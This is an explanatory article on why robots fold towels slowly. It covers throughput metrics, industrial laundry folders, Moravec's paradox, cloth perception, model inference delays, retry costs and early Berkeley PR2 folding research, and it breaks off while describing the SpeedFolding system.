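# Why robots are slow at folding towels, and how benchmark progress differs from physical competence

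## What folding a towel asks of a robot, and how its speed is measured

Robots can now outrun the fastest human sprinter, but they still fold towels more slowly than a laundry worker. Fung reports in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. According to Popular Science, the French company Gobano Robotics claimed in the same year that its purpose-built towel folder works at 68 percent of a human worker's rate.

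Running is locomotion, in which a robot moves its own body, while folding is manipulation, in which it changes the state of objects by touching them. A towel is also a deformable object, and Longhini, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unfolding the Literature*, a review of research on robotic cloth handling, that applying force to such an object both moves and reshapes it. A running track keeps its shape, and, as Fung remarks, the finish line stays where it is.

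### From heap to stack

The robot must first pick up a single towel from a heap of clean ones. A gripper that closes on the nearest bulge of cloth may lift two towels together, or lift one by its middle. The robot then has to find a corner or an edge to hold, and the corners may well be underneath. No two heaps look alike, and David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Knowable Magazine in *Need laundry folded?* that this variety is harder for robots to handle than the fabric itself.

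Once the robot holds two corners, it can spread the towel and lay it flat. Engineers at ARM Hub, a robotics centre in Queensland, built a prototype for these early stages for a laundry that handles 700,000 towels and sheets a week. The laundry's operations manager had found no machine on the market that could pluck, shake, place and flatten linen. In the process Trend (2022) describes, computer vision searched for a "grabbable corner", a learned model predicted where the towel's edges probably were, and two arms then unfolded the towel together. The prototype ran below production speed.

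The robot can now start folding, which is the easiest part to describe. It brings one edge over to the opposite edge, repeats the fold, and places the towel squarely on a pile without dragging the one below. Longhini and colleagues note that researchers who study folding typically start with the cloth already flat on a table. Some public demonstrations do too. When LG showed its home robot CLOiD in January 2026, it took 30 seconds to fold one towel that a person had laid out in front of it, and Popular Science reports that it could not have fetched the towel from a hamper. The 30 seconds therefore cover perhaps half of the job.

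The robot has to detect and correct its own mistakes throughout. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, trained one to fold towels in 2025. According to BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables*, the skills Figure reported include tracing an edge with a thumb, pinching corners, untangling towels and correcting errors. A towel that slips during the last fold may have to go through every earlier stage again. Gobano's robot deliberately starts over when it fails with a towel, putting it back on the heap and trying again later.

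### The robot and its policy

A typical folding robot has two arms, each a chain of motor-driven joints ending in a gripper that opens and closes like pincers. It views the cloth through one or more cameras. Some robots also have touch or force sensors, but these detect far less than the skin of a human hand, which senses texture, temperature and damp.

The *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. It runs in a loop, taking in a camera image, directing the motors to move the cloth, and then taking in a new image.

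Engineers can write the policy by hand. In the simplest version, called pick and place, software finds a point on the cloth, and the gripper carries it to a second point along a preset path. If the cloth is heavier than the programmer assumed, or a button gets in the way, the robot follows the same path anyway. A more elaborate program contains a model of the cloth, such as a mesh of small masses joined by springs, and searches for the movement that produces the best fold in the model. According to Longhini and colleagues, physics-based models only approximate real cloth, and engineers have to refit them to each new textile.

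Imitation learning removes the need for most of the handwritten rules. People perform the task many times, often by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), and a training procedure adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded movements. Sunday Robotics, a Californian company, records its demonstrations without a robot, from people wearing gloves fitted with sensors.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error against a reward, a number that rises as the cloth approaches the desired shape. It needs many attempts and a way to compute the reward, and someone or something has to crumple the towel again after each attempt. Longhini and colleagues explain that most researchers therefore train the policy in a simulator and then move it to a real robot. Developers also combine RL with human demonstrations. According to Popular Science, Gobano starts with demonstrations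 and then trains the policy in simulation with RL.

### Success, speed and help

Companies and laboratories usually report a *success rate* first, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, usually within a time limit. One common score for a fold in half is Intersection over Union, the area where the two halves overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect fold scores 1. Knowable Magazine cites a 2024 study in which pick and place scored 0.41 on a rectangular cloth, while AdaFold, a program that corrects its path during the fold, scored 0.83. The success rate depends on the pass mark, since a fold that scores 0.83 succeeds if the mark is 0.8 but fails if it is 0.9. The score also doesn't include how long the fold took.

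For speed one needs the *cycle time*, the seconds from the start of one item to the start of the next, including retries. *Throughput* is the number of items completed correctly per hour, and it combines the two:

throughput = (3,600 ÷ cycle time in seconds) × success rate

*Human-relative throughput* is the robot's throughput as a percentage of a human worker's on the same task.

Suppose two robots and a worker each fold 99 out of 100 towels correctly. The worker starts a towel every 15 seconds, the first robot every 20 seconds and the second every 120 seconds. Per hour, the worker produces about 238 correctly folded towels, the first robot 178 and the second 30. Although the robots have the same success rate, human-relative throughput is 75 percent for the first and 12.5 percent for the second.

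A robot can achieve a high success rate because it is good at the task or because it is allowed many retries, which make it slower. If its gripper catches a corner on half of its tries and the rules allow seven tries, it will get hold of a corner 99.2 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁷). At ten seconds a try, this step will take about 20 seconds per towel on average, and up to 70.

Measuring speed is also complicated by *interventions*, meaning any human help during a run, by hand or by remote control. Isaac 0, a stationary folding robot that the company Weave sells to households, takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load of laundry, and a Weave employee can take over remotely when it can't handle a garment, as Gamereactor reports in *You need a laundry robot*. The result depends considerably on whether such a garment counts as a success and whether the total includes the employee's time. Fung prefers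 to ask how long a robot can work before someone has to step in.

There is no settled practice for measuring folding speed. Sunday Robotics has proposed that companies state what their robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in each new setting. In News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), its chief executive, Tony Zhao, complained of "apples-to-oranges comparisons" between demonstrations. The complaint is fair, although Sunday has a product to sell and its proposal, as reported, does not mention speed.

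### Why folding machines are fast

Commercial laundries have machines that fold towels very quickly. Electrolux's *FLAP-FOLDER BASE DATASHEET* describes one in which belts carry the towel into the machine, air jets blow it between counter-rotating rollers to make two lengthwise folds, and a further section adds one crosswise fold. The hourly output depends partly on the "operator's skill", because a person takes each towel from the heap, finds its edge and lays it on the belt. MedicalExpo's listing *sheet folder with stacking system* describes a similar machine that starts folding automatically once the towel is on the conveyor, then sorts and stacks.

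When a machine folds the towels, the person feeding it is the slow part. CLM's *Small Piece Folder Specifications* (2017) advertise a machine "capable of folding faster than your operators can feed" it, and JENSEN's *Meet the Butterfly Classic* makes much the same claim for its own folder. These machines don't have to find a towel's corners, because each towel arrives singly, flat and square to the belt. They can therefore fold every towel with the same puff of air, timed the same way.

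Manufacturers have therefore turned to automating the feeding. The device described in JENSEN's *THOR Towel* hands single towels to an operator. The feeders described in JENSEN's *BLIZZ* and *Evolution Spider* need no operator; they separate the towels, align them and pass them to a folder. VELUM, a system from the Munich company Sewts, does the same work with two ordinary industrial arms. According to FANUC, which makes the arms, the first uses a vision system to pick up one towel and put it on a conveyor. The second places the towel between two grippers on a rail, which move apart until it is fully extended. *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives VELUM's rate at its first customer.

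| How the towel reaches the folder | Towels or similar items per hour | Seconds per item | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with single towels delivered to hand | 1,200–1,500 | 2.4–3.0 | JENSEN |
| Operator, fully by hand | 800–1,000 (implied by the row above, which JENSEN puts 50 percent higher) | 3.6–4.5 | JENSEN |
| Evolution Spider feeder | up to 600 | 6.0 | JENSEN |
| VELUM robot feeder | 500–600 | 6.0–7.2 | IFR |
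| BLIZZ robot feeder | 500 (daily average) | 7.2 | JENSEN |

These figures all come from sellers or a trade body, and they imply different human speeds. IFR calls VELUM's 500 to 600 items an hour comparable to a human operator, but that rate would be only 50 to 75 percent of the 800 to 1,000 an hour that JENSEN's numbers imply for a person. A robot's speed relative to a person's therefore means little unless the human rate is also given. The robot's own rate varies too. At another laundry, two VELUM cells together prepare up to 700 towels an hour by FANUC's count, or about 350 each.

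The table also shows that a feeder and a folder together can already take a towel from heap to stack every six or seven seconds. They are this fast because they split the job among stations, so that several towels are in progress at once, and because they accept only a limited range of laundry. BLIZZ, for example, takes towels between 50 by 70 and 90 by 150 centimetres but not washcloths or pillowcases. The common remark that robots are slow with towels applies to those that do the whole job with one pair of arms, especially those that must handle whatever a household owns.

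Engineers describe this difference in terms of structured and unstructured settings. In a structured setting, someone has arranged the objects and their positions for the robot, as on a production line where parts arrive in known places. In an unstructured setting, nobody has done this. The standard example is a home, where clothes, toys, children and pets all move about. Most real places fall in between. In an industrial laundry, how each towel lies in the heap is unpredictable, but every item is a towel, and the lighting and table stay the same.

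### Moravec's paradox

The difficulty of towel folding for robots is an example of Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was thinking of the early laboratories. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalled that in the 1970s programs for pure reasoning worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who has worked on towel folding, likewise told NPR in 2015 that what children learn up to the age of ten is the hardest thing to get a robot to do.

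Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. The older skills are therefore highly refined and mostly unconscious, so they feel easy to us even though engineers have a great deal to reproduce. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, considers this incomplete because basic communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that a skill must have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction all that time. He also suggests that the pattern surprises us because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed ordinary ones, and nearly everyone is good at handling objects.

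*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, rejects the paradox almost entirely. It argues that nobody has tested the idea by sampling tasks and rating how hard each is for people and for machines. It says researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty even if none exists across all tasks. The essay also casts doubt on whether abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Finally, it points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012, so it may be unsafe to assume that robotics will stay hard.

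These objections seem strong against the paradox as a general law or a forecasting tool. They are weaker against the narrow observation that people fold towels easily and robots do not, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. But even there the paradox only describes a pattern. Evolution may explain why people handle cloth quickly, but it does not explain how a robot spends its 30 seconds on a towel, or which part of that time a better gripper, camera or policy would save.

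## Why cloth, contact and delay cost time

The robot spends some of those 30 seconds working out how the towel is lying. Six numbers describe how a wooden block is lying, three for its position and three for its orientation (together, its *pose*). A robot can use them to work out where every point of the block is, including those on the side facing away from the camera. A towel has no pose in this sense, because each part of it can move separately. A fairly coarse computer model of a towel, a grid of 20 by 20 points with three coordinates each, contains 1,200 numbers. If the towel is moving, the velocities add another 1,200.

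The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Cloth hardly stretches, so neighbouring points stay close together, and a robot that only has to fold the towel can ignore most of the wrinkles. But it has to find the corners and edges, and a camera records only the top surface of a heap. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the way towels behave as "partially observable" because of wrinkles and hidden parts. Two heaps can look identical from above but have their corners in different places, and the robot can't tell them apart from one picture, however much computation it uses. It has to lift or shake the cloth and look again, which takes time.

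Flattening the towel removes most of this difficulty. About five numbers describe a towel spread out on a table: two for its position, one for its angle, and two for its length and width. The first fold hides half of it again, but the robot has just put that half there and can assume it hasn't moved. Folding machines, and experiments that start with flat cloth, therefore avoid most of the problem.

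### Friction, layers and touch

A robot's grip on a towel holds only while friction at the fingers exceeds the pull on the cloth. The pull comes from the weight of the hanging towel, from accelerating it, and from anything it drags against. Squeezing harder makes slipping less likely, but the fingers must first get around the cloth, and a gripper that reaches further into a heap is more likely to close on two layers or two towels. This mistake is hard to detect because a second layer widens the finger opening by only a few millimetres, and the fingers often block the camera's view.

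A robot can lose a lot of time by gripping more than one layer of a towel. In the tests at Xiaomi, a two-armed robot took a towel from a tray, flung it out flat, folded it in half twice and put it aside. With one version of the policy, the robot often gripped several layers before the fling, so the towel stayed bunched up. A person would probably have felt the extra thickness, but the robot flung the towel again and again instead of letting go and taking a new hold.

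Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots cannot become dexterous without this sense of touch. He cites research that estimated there are about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings in the fingers detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles once she has one, and takes four times as long.

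Brooks therefore thinks that video of people using their hands leaves out too much for a robot to learn dexterity from it, though Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids this way. Learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, but he argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form based on human senses or language. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep compressed voices understandable to distant listeners. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers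 when humanoids are coming, but the result of the match experiment doesn't depend on that interest.

Towels are an awkward example for Brooks's case. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explained in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) why robots can fold towels and T-shirts without finger sensors. The robot can see how it is holding the cloth, its fingers only need to open and close, and a precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Holson then set 15 everyday tasks. He thought many of them, such as using a key or spreading peanut butter, would demand more, and he expected the hardest to take at least a year.

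Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. The company's robots have no force sensors. They probably manage without them because a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, records how the rubber fingertips and the object deform. The policy can infer the force from that, much as a person can judge how hard a knife is pressing by how far the bread sinks.

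Physical Intelligence reports in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it started from an existing model and collected less than nine hours of new data for most of the tasks, which included folding an inside-out T-shirt. The average success rate was 52 percent. The company is reporting on its own robots, and Holson warns that they might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the view that robots can't learn delicate contact from cameras alone.

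The company's results are weaker evidence about speed, because it gives success rates rather than times. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match. A robot without touch may likewise be able to do most of what a person does with cloth and still be slow, because it has to wait until it can see a slip or an extra layer.

### Reaction delay and pauses

A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second with a reaction delay of 0.1 seconds travels 5 centimetres before it can correct its course, which is more than Holson's one to three centimetres. To stay within 2 centimetres with the same delay, the hand has to slow to 0.2 metres per second. The highest safe speed is the error the task allows divided by the delay. This limit applies only where the robot may have to correct itself, such as when it reaches for a corner that is still swinging. The delay matters much less while the robot carries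 a well-held edge across the table.

Most of the delay is computing time. Many recent folding robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network pre-trained on images and text and then trained to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A large VLA takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds for one computation, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026). If the network runs on a separate server, communication adds to this, typically 10 to 15 milliseconds in the system that *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes.

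A robot arm needs a new command perhaps 20 or 30 times a second, which is often faster than a VLA can compute one. The model therefore outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements. Xiaomi's chunks contain 30 movements and last one second. The robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk before it takes a new picture and computes the next chunk.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot stands still while it computes. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that takes about 150 milliseconds per computation. A robot that takes 20 steps a second would pause for three steps after every eight. In Chen's tests, which were run in simulation with artificially added delays, robots that stopped to compute were halted for 27 to 55 percent of their steps. The share rises when the arm moves faster, because the pauses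 stay the same length. Computing during the movement cut π0.5's average time per success from about 10.8 to 8.3 seconds. The simulated arm handled household objects rather than cloth.

When a robot computes while moving, its arm has left the position in the picture by the time a new chunk is ready, so switching straight to that chunk may make the arm jerk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, proposed *real-time chunking*, which fixes the first movements of the new chunk to those the robot will make while computing it. The method then fills in the rest to match, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. A later version also supplies these fixed movements during training.

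The Xiaomi robot that kept flinging its bunched-up towel had learned in this second way. Cai and colleagues think the network had learned a shortcut. Successive movements are usually similar, so it could predict the next ones fairly well by continuing the previous ones, without making much use of the camera images. They changed the network so that it could use the fixed movements to predict only the ones right after them, and had to rely on the camera images for later ones. The new version folded 1.2 towels a minute, while the version with the shortcut, a version that paused to compute, and π0.5 each folded about 1.0. The company ran each model for only two half-hours, so the difference is about a dozen towels. The version that paused was no slower than the one with the shortcut, presumably because the repeated flings used up the time saved by not pausing.

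Two other methods from 2026 handle the delay differently. In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) have the robot predict what its cameras will show when the new chunk takes effect, and compute the chunk from that prediction. They report that robots using real-time chunking or a rival method still moved jerkily and finished later than theirs. Such models normally produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining the whole chunk in about ten rounds. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finishes the next movement in a single round, because it is easier to predict than one a second away, and sends it to the arm while refining the rest.

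Lu and colleagues also show how to calculate the average reaction time. Let L be the time from taking a picture to having the new movements, and E the time the robot spends carrying out part of a chunk before it takes the next picture. If a towel slips just before a picture, the robot responds after L. If it slips just after one, the robot responds only after a whole further cycle, which lasts L + E when it stops to compute and E when it computes while moving. Averaging the best and worst cases gives

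stopping to compute: 1.5L + 0.5E

computing while moving: L + 0.5E

They measured L for π0.5 on two graphics cards, the powerful RTX 4090 and the cheaper RTX 4060, and used L to calculate the reaction times.

| Execution method | Average reaction, RTX 4090 | Average reaction, RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping to compute (L = 80 and 303 ms) | 170 ms | 622 ms |
| Computing while moving (same L) | 130 ms | 470 ms |
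| FASTER (L = 62 and 239 ms for the first movement) | 112 ms | 372 ms |

A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 6.5 centimetres in 130 milliseconds and 23.5 centimetres in 470 milliseconds. The choice of graphics card therefore matters more here than the method.

Lu and colleagues tested the methods on table tennis, picking up a drink and folding a towel twice. At table tennis, the robot that stopped to compute failed to respond to the incoming balls. On the other two tasks, it did clearly worse than the robots that computed while moving, and its pauses made it the slowest. A towel on a table stays still, so a slow reaction does less harm there than at table tennis, and engineers can remove most of the pauses. In Xiaomi's test, a robot with an 80-millisecond delay and no pauses still needed 50 seconds per towel.

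### What retries cost

Failed attempts can cost more than computing does. Suppose that a stage of the job, such as catching a corner, takes t seconds and works with probability p, and that the robot repeats it until it works. The robot spends t seconds in any case. With probability 1 − p it is then back where it began, so the expected time E satisfies E = t + (1 − p)E, which gives E = t/p. For a job with several stages, the expected times add up:

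expected time = t₁/p₁ + t₂/p₂ + … + tₙ/pₙ

Suppose a task has five stages of 6 seconds each, so it would take 30 seconds if nothing went wrong. If each stage works 80 percent of the time and the robot repeats failures until they succeed, the expected total is 5 × 6 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 seconds. Moving twice as fast helps only if the robot stays accurate. If a stage takes 3 seconds instead of 6 but works 40 percent of the time instead of 80, its expected time is still 7.5 seconds.

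Failures are more expensive when they undo earlier work, as when the towel slips out of both grippers and falls in a heap. If every failure sends the robot back to the start, the expected time for n equal stages is

t × (1 − pⁿ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

At 80 percent success per stage, an attempt lasts about 20 seconds on average because many attempts end early. Only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of attempts get through all five stages, so the robot needs about three attempts on average to succeed.

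| Success rate of each stage (illustration) | Robot repeats only the failed stage | Robot returns to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 37.5 s | 62 s |
| 95 percent | 31.6 s | 35 s |
| 100 percent | 30 s | 30 s |

Raising the success rate from 80 to 95 percent saves 6 seconds in the middle column and 27 in the last. Real robots fall somewhere between the two, although Gobano is close to the last column because it puts a failed towel back on the heap. The formulas also assume that each try is independent of the one before. Xiaomi's repeated flings show how this assumption can fail, since a robot that responds to the same situation with the same movement may fail indefinitely.

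They assume, too, that a failure takes no longer than a success. Often it takes much longer, because the robot struggles on until a time limit ends the attempt. If successes take S seconds, failures take F seconds and the success rate is p, then

average time per success = S + F × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a robot folds a towel in 40 seconds, succeeds 90 percent of the time, and gives up after 120 seconds when it fails. It needs an average of 53 seconds per folded towel, counting failed attempts. If it cuts its folding time to 20 seconds, that average falls only if it still succeeds more than 78 percent of the time. If failed attempts took no longer than successful ones, the threshold would be 45 percent.

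Chen derives the same break-even point in a more general form and tests it in simulation. On one set of tasks, π0.5 achieved 8.3 successes per 50 seconds at normal speed, 10.5 at one and a half times that speed, and 8.0 at double speed. At double speed its success rate fell to 83 percent, just below the break-even rate of 84.1 percent. Robots may therefore move slowly even when their motors could go faster, because the extra speed would reduce their throughput.

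### The pace of the demonstrations

A policy trained by imitation learning also tends to move at the speed of the people who demonstrated the task, and people are slow when they work through a robot. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report*, recorded about 110 hours of operators folding T-shirts and shorts by teleoperation. The demonstrations averaged four and a half minutes, so a policy that copied them perfectly would take just as long over each garment.

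Most people can fold a T-shirt by hand in well under a minute, but when they control a robot they have only an open-and-close gripper and little or no sense of force. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, add that novices hesitate where experienced operators do not, and that a policy trained on their demonstrations learns the hesitations along with the task. *SpeedTuning* (2026) says that fast, accurate teleoperation is hard even for experts, so it uses reinforcement learning to choose the speed and reports gains of over 2.4 times. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, assume that slow demonstrations are the main reason for slow policies. They also note that researchers commonly speed up videos of their robots by two to ten times, so viewers may not realise how slow the robots are.

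One remedy is to have people record demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which is faster than teleoperating a robot. Moon and colleagues tried keeping only the fastest recordings, but this worked badly. They selected episodes that ran at one and a half times the usual pace from a large collection of teleoperated demonstrations, and the policy trained on these was only 7 percent faster than one trained on the whole collection. On a real robot, a policy trained only on the fastest quarter of handheld recordings succeeded at stacking cups in 9 of 30 trials, perhaps because it had too few examples.

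They had more success when they kept all the recordings and changed the timing. They trained a network to predict how fast a quick demonstrator would move along each part of a path, then replayed every demonstration at the predicted speeds before training the policy. The robot now stacked the cups in 3.5 seconds instead of 6.0 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. This suggests that much of the original slowness came from the demonstrators, not the task. But cloth reacts to speed in ways that rigid cups do not.

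If a gripper follows the same path in half the time, its speed doubles and its accelerations quadruple. The force needed to accelerate the cloth also quadruples, and air resistance rises by about as much, while the cloth's weight, its stiffness and the friction that holds it in the gripper stay the same. A towel edge that hung almost straight down at the original speed now trails behind the gripper and lands somewhere else, perhaps creased. The towel is also more likely to slip from the gripper. The policy must then handle arrangements of cloth that none of its demonstrations contained.

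The robot's arm also follows commands with some error, and Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIL* that this error changes with speed, which again puts the policy in unfamiliar situations. A stiffer controller follows commands more closely, but *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control* (2026) notes that it can press too hard on whatever the arm touches and trigger the robot's protective stop. The gripper still closes at its normal speed. Chen calculates that an arm running at double speed could be 4 centimetres ahead of its planned position by the time the gripper has closed, so he returns the arm to normal speed whenever the gripper moves. Without this rule, the success rate fell from 93.5 to 86 percent.

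Moon and colleagues found that changing the controller greatly improved a robot's success at folding towels. The usual controller sends the arm towards each target without planning around the limits of its motors. Theirs follows the intended pace but slows down wherever the arm would exceed a limit. A policy trained on the original timing folded the towel in 13 percent of trials with the usual controller and 97 percent with theirs. At least in that experiment, most of the failures came from how the arm carried out its movements, not from the choice of movements or the cloth.

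## The Berkeley towel folder and the programmed systems after it

The first general-purpose robot to fold towels reliably took about 25 minutes per towel. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Marco Cusumano-Towner, Jinna Lei and Pieter Abbeel programmed it at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. They used a prototype of the PR2, a two-armed mobile robot made by the Californian company Willow Garage. It had ordinary pincer grippers and no special tools for cloth.

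Robots could already fold a towel that lay in a known position. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) reports that the bottleneck was getting the towel into that position from a heap, because most computer vision was designed for rigid objects and could not handle the variation in towels' shape, colour and texture.

### Finding two corners

In each trial, the robot picked up a randomly dropped towel from a table by a point near the middle and turned it slowly in front of two high-resolution cameras. For each pixel in one image, software searched for the same spot on the towel in a second image taken from a different angle. The closer a spot is to the cameras, the more it shifts between the two images, so the matches gave a three-dimensional map of the cloth. The program then searched the map for places where the distance jumps, because these usually mark a border of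 the towel. To find a corner, it tested many small random samples of border points and kept the corner that agreed with most of the other points. The borders depend on the shape of the cloth and not on its colour or pattern, so the program also worked on unfamiliar towels.

The robot took hold of the corner with its free gripper, let go with the other, and repeated the search. Roboticists call this change of hold a *regrasp*. Once the robot held two adjacent corners, the towel hung from one edge, and the robot could finish with a fixed sequence of movements. It folded the towel on the table, smoothed it after each fold and put it on a stack.

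Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report in *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010) that their robot succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels and also folded a pile of five. The towels varied widely in size, material and appearance. Fifty successes in 50 trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 93 percent or more, which is still impressive, but the success count doesn't show how many retries the robot needed.

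It also leaves out how long each towel took to fold. A reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* quotes the paper's average as 1,478 seconds per towel, or 2.4 towels an hour. A 2015 KHSU radio report, *robots are really bad at folding towels*, gives 20 minutes. Torrone notes in *Towel folding robot* that the laboratory's video ran at 50 times real speed, so at that speed an average towel would take about half a minute.

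### Where the 25 minutes went

In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), Abbeel described the slowest step. Matching all the pixels in one pair of images took two to three seconds. The program needed many pairs from different angles, so finding a corner took "maybe five minutes", and then the robot had to repeat the search for the second corner. Five minutes is enough to match 100 to 150 pairs, although turning the towel presumably took some of that time.

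By this estimate, finding both corners took about 10 of the 25 minutes. Picking up the towel, changing hands, folding, smoothing and stacking must have taken most of the other 15. Even with an infinitely fast computer, the robot would have taken nearly 60 times as long as a person who folds a towel in 15 seconds.

The laboratory later got its PR2, by then nicknamed BRETT, down to a minute and a half per towel, according to a KHSU news report. That would be 40 towels an hour if every fold succeeded. The report doesn't include the number of trials or a success rate, but the figure helps show how much later systems improved. The robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby suit.

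### Replacing the map with an outline

Abbeel's group also looked for a way to do without the three-dimensional map. Cusumano-Towner, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *Bringing Clothing into Desired Configurations with Limited Perception*, used only the way a garment hangs. Their PR2 held the garment up with one gripper, took hold of its lowest point with the other, let go at the top, and did the same again. After two or three rounds, the gripper usually ended up at one of a few places on the garment, wherever it had started. With trousers, for example, it alternated between the ends of the two legs. (The university's article speaks of hundreds of regrasps, but the paper gives two or three.)

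The program started with a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a garment and a point on it that the gripper might be holding. All of them were equally probable at first. For every garment, the program had a simple computer model, a mesh of about 300 triangles based on three measurements. Suppose the gripper holds a known point, and point j hangs a distance dⱼ below it in the model. The probability that j is the lowest point on the real garment is then

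P(j is lowest) = e^(λdⱼ) ÷ (e^(λd₁) + e^(λd₂) + … + e^(λd_N))

where N is the number of points in the mesh and λ expresses how closely the model matches real cloth. To take a made-up example, let λ be 0.5 per centimetre and let a garment have just three points, hanging 60, 58 and 40 centimetres down. The 60-centimetre point is the lowest with a probability of 73 percent and the 58-centimetre point with 27 percent, while the remaining point has almost no chance. The formula thus allows for small errors in the model but rules out large ones.

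After the last regrasp, the robot measured how far down the garment hung. If it hung down 70 centimetres, a hypothesis that predicted 40 became very unlikely. The robot then held the garment up with both grippers and recorded its outline against a green background. The program compared this outline with the one each hypothesis predicted, matching corners and other distinctive features rather than just measuring how much the shapes overlapped, because the overlap varied greatly with small differences in the grip.

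Even when the robot knew how it was holding a garment, it could be holding it at the wrong points for folding. If one gripper holds a corner of a towel, the lowest point is the diagonally opposite corner, and holding those two corners is wrong for folding the towel edge to edge. The robot therefore laid the garment on the table and picked it up by two other points, repeating this as needed until it held the pair that the user had specified. The program planned the shortest such sequence in advance.

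Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the method on two shirts, a pair of trousers, a skirt, a towel and two items of baby clothing. The program correctly identified which of the seven articles it was handling in 36 of 40 runs. When it was given the article's identity, it located both grippers to within 5 centimetres in 38 of 40 runs. The whole procedure worked in 20 of 30 trials. In nine of the ten failures, the robot could not reach the next point it had to grip. The other failure came from an error in estimating how the robot was holding the garment.

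Recognising the cloth was therefore no longer the main cause of failure, and it had probably become faster too. Comparing outlines took one or two minutes when there were five possible garments, whereas finding two corners had taken about ten minutes in 2010. But the new method required someone to measure every garment beforehand. The trials also ended with the robot holding the garment, by the shoulders for example, so 20 out of 30 is not a success rate for folding. The researchers did not report how long the whole procedure took.

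Other programs dealt with the folding itself. Miller, Fritz and colleagues gave each type of garment an adjustable outline, which software fitted to the real garment to find the collar, the sleeves and the places to fold. In *A Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Algorithm for Robotic Folding of Clothes*, Lakshmanan, Sachdev and colleagues described a planner for cloth already lying flat on a table. A PR2 could fold the cloth, drag it closer or drive around the table, and the planner searched for the fastest sequence of these actions.

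Lakshmanan and colleagues kept the search manageable by assuming that cloth has no thickness or stiffness, does not stretch and never slides over itself. They also assumed it has no momentum, which is roughly true only if the robot moves slowly. The planner therefore minimised folding time within a model that excluded fast movements.

### How SpeedFolding works

In *SpeedFolding*, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) used the cloth's momentum instead. Their system, from Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ran on ABB's two-armed YuMi robot. It combined the two ways of making a policy, using a neural network to smooth the garment and a handwritten program to fold it.

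The robot starts by taking a picture from above that also records distance. The network then chooses one of three movements:

- In a *fling*, the robot grips two points, lifts the garment and stretches it until force sensors in the arms register a set tension. It then swings the garment forward and back while lowering it to the table.
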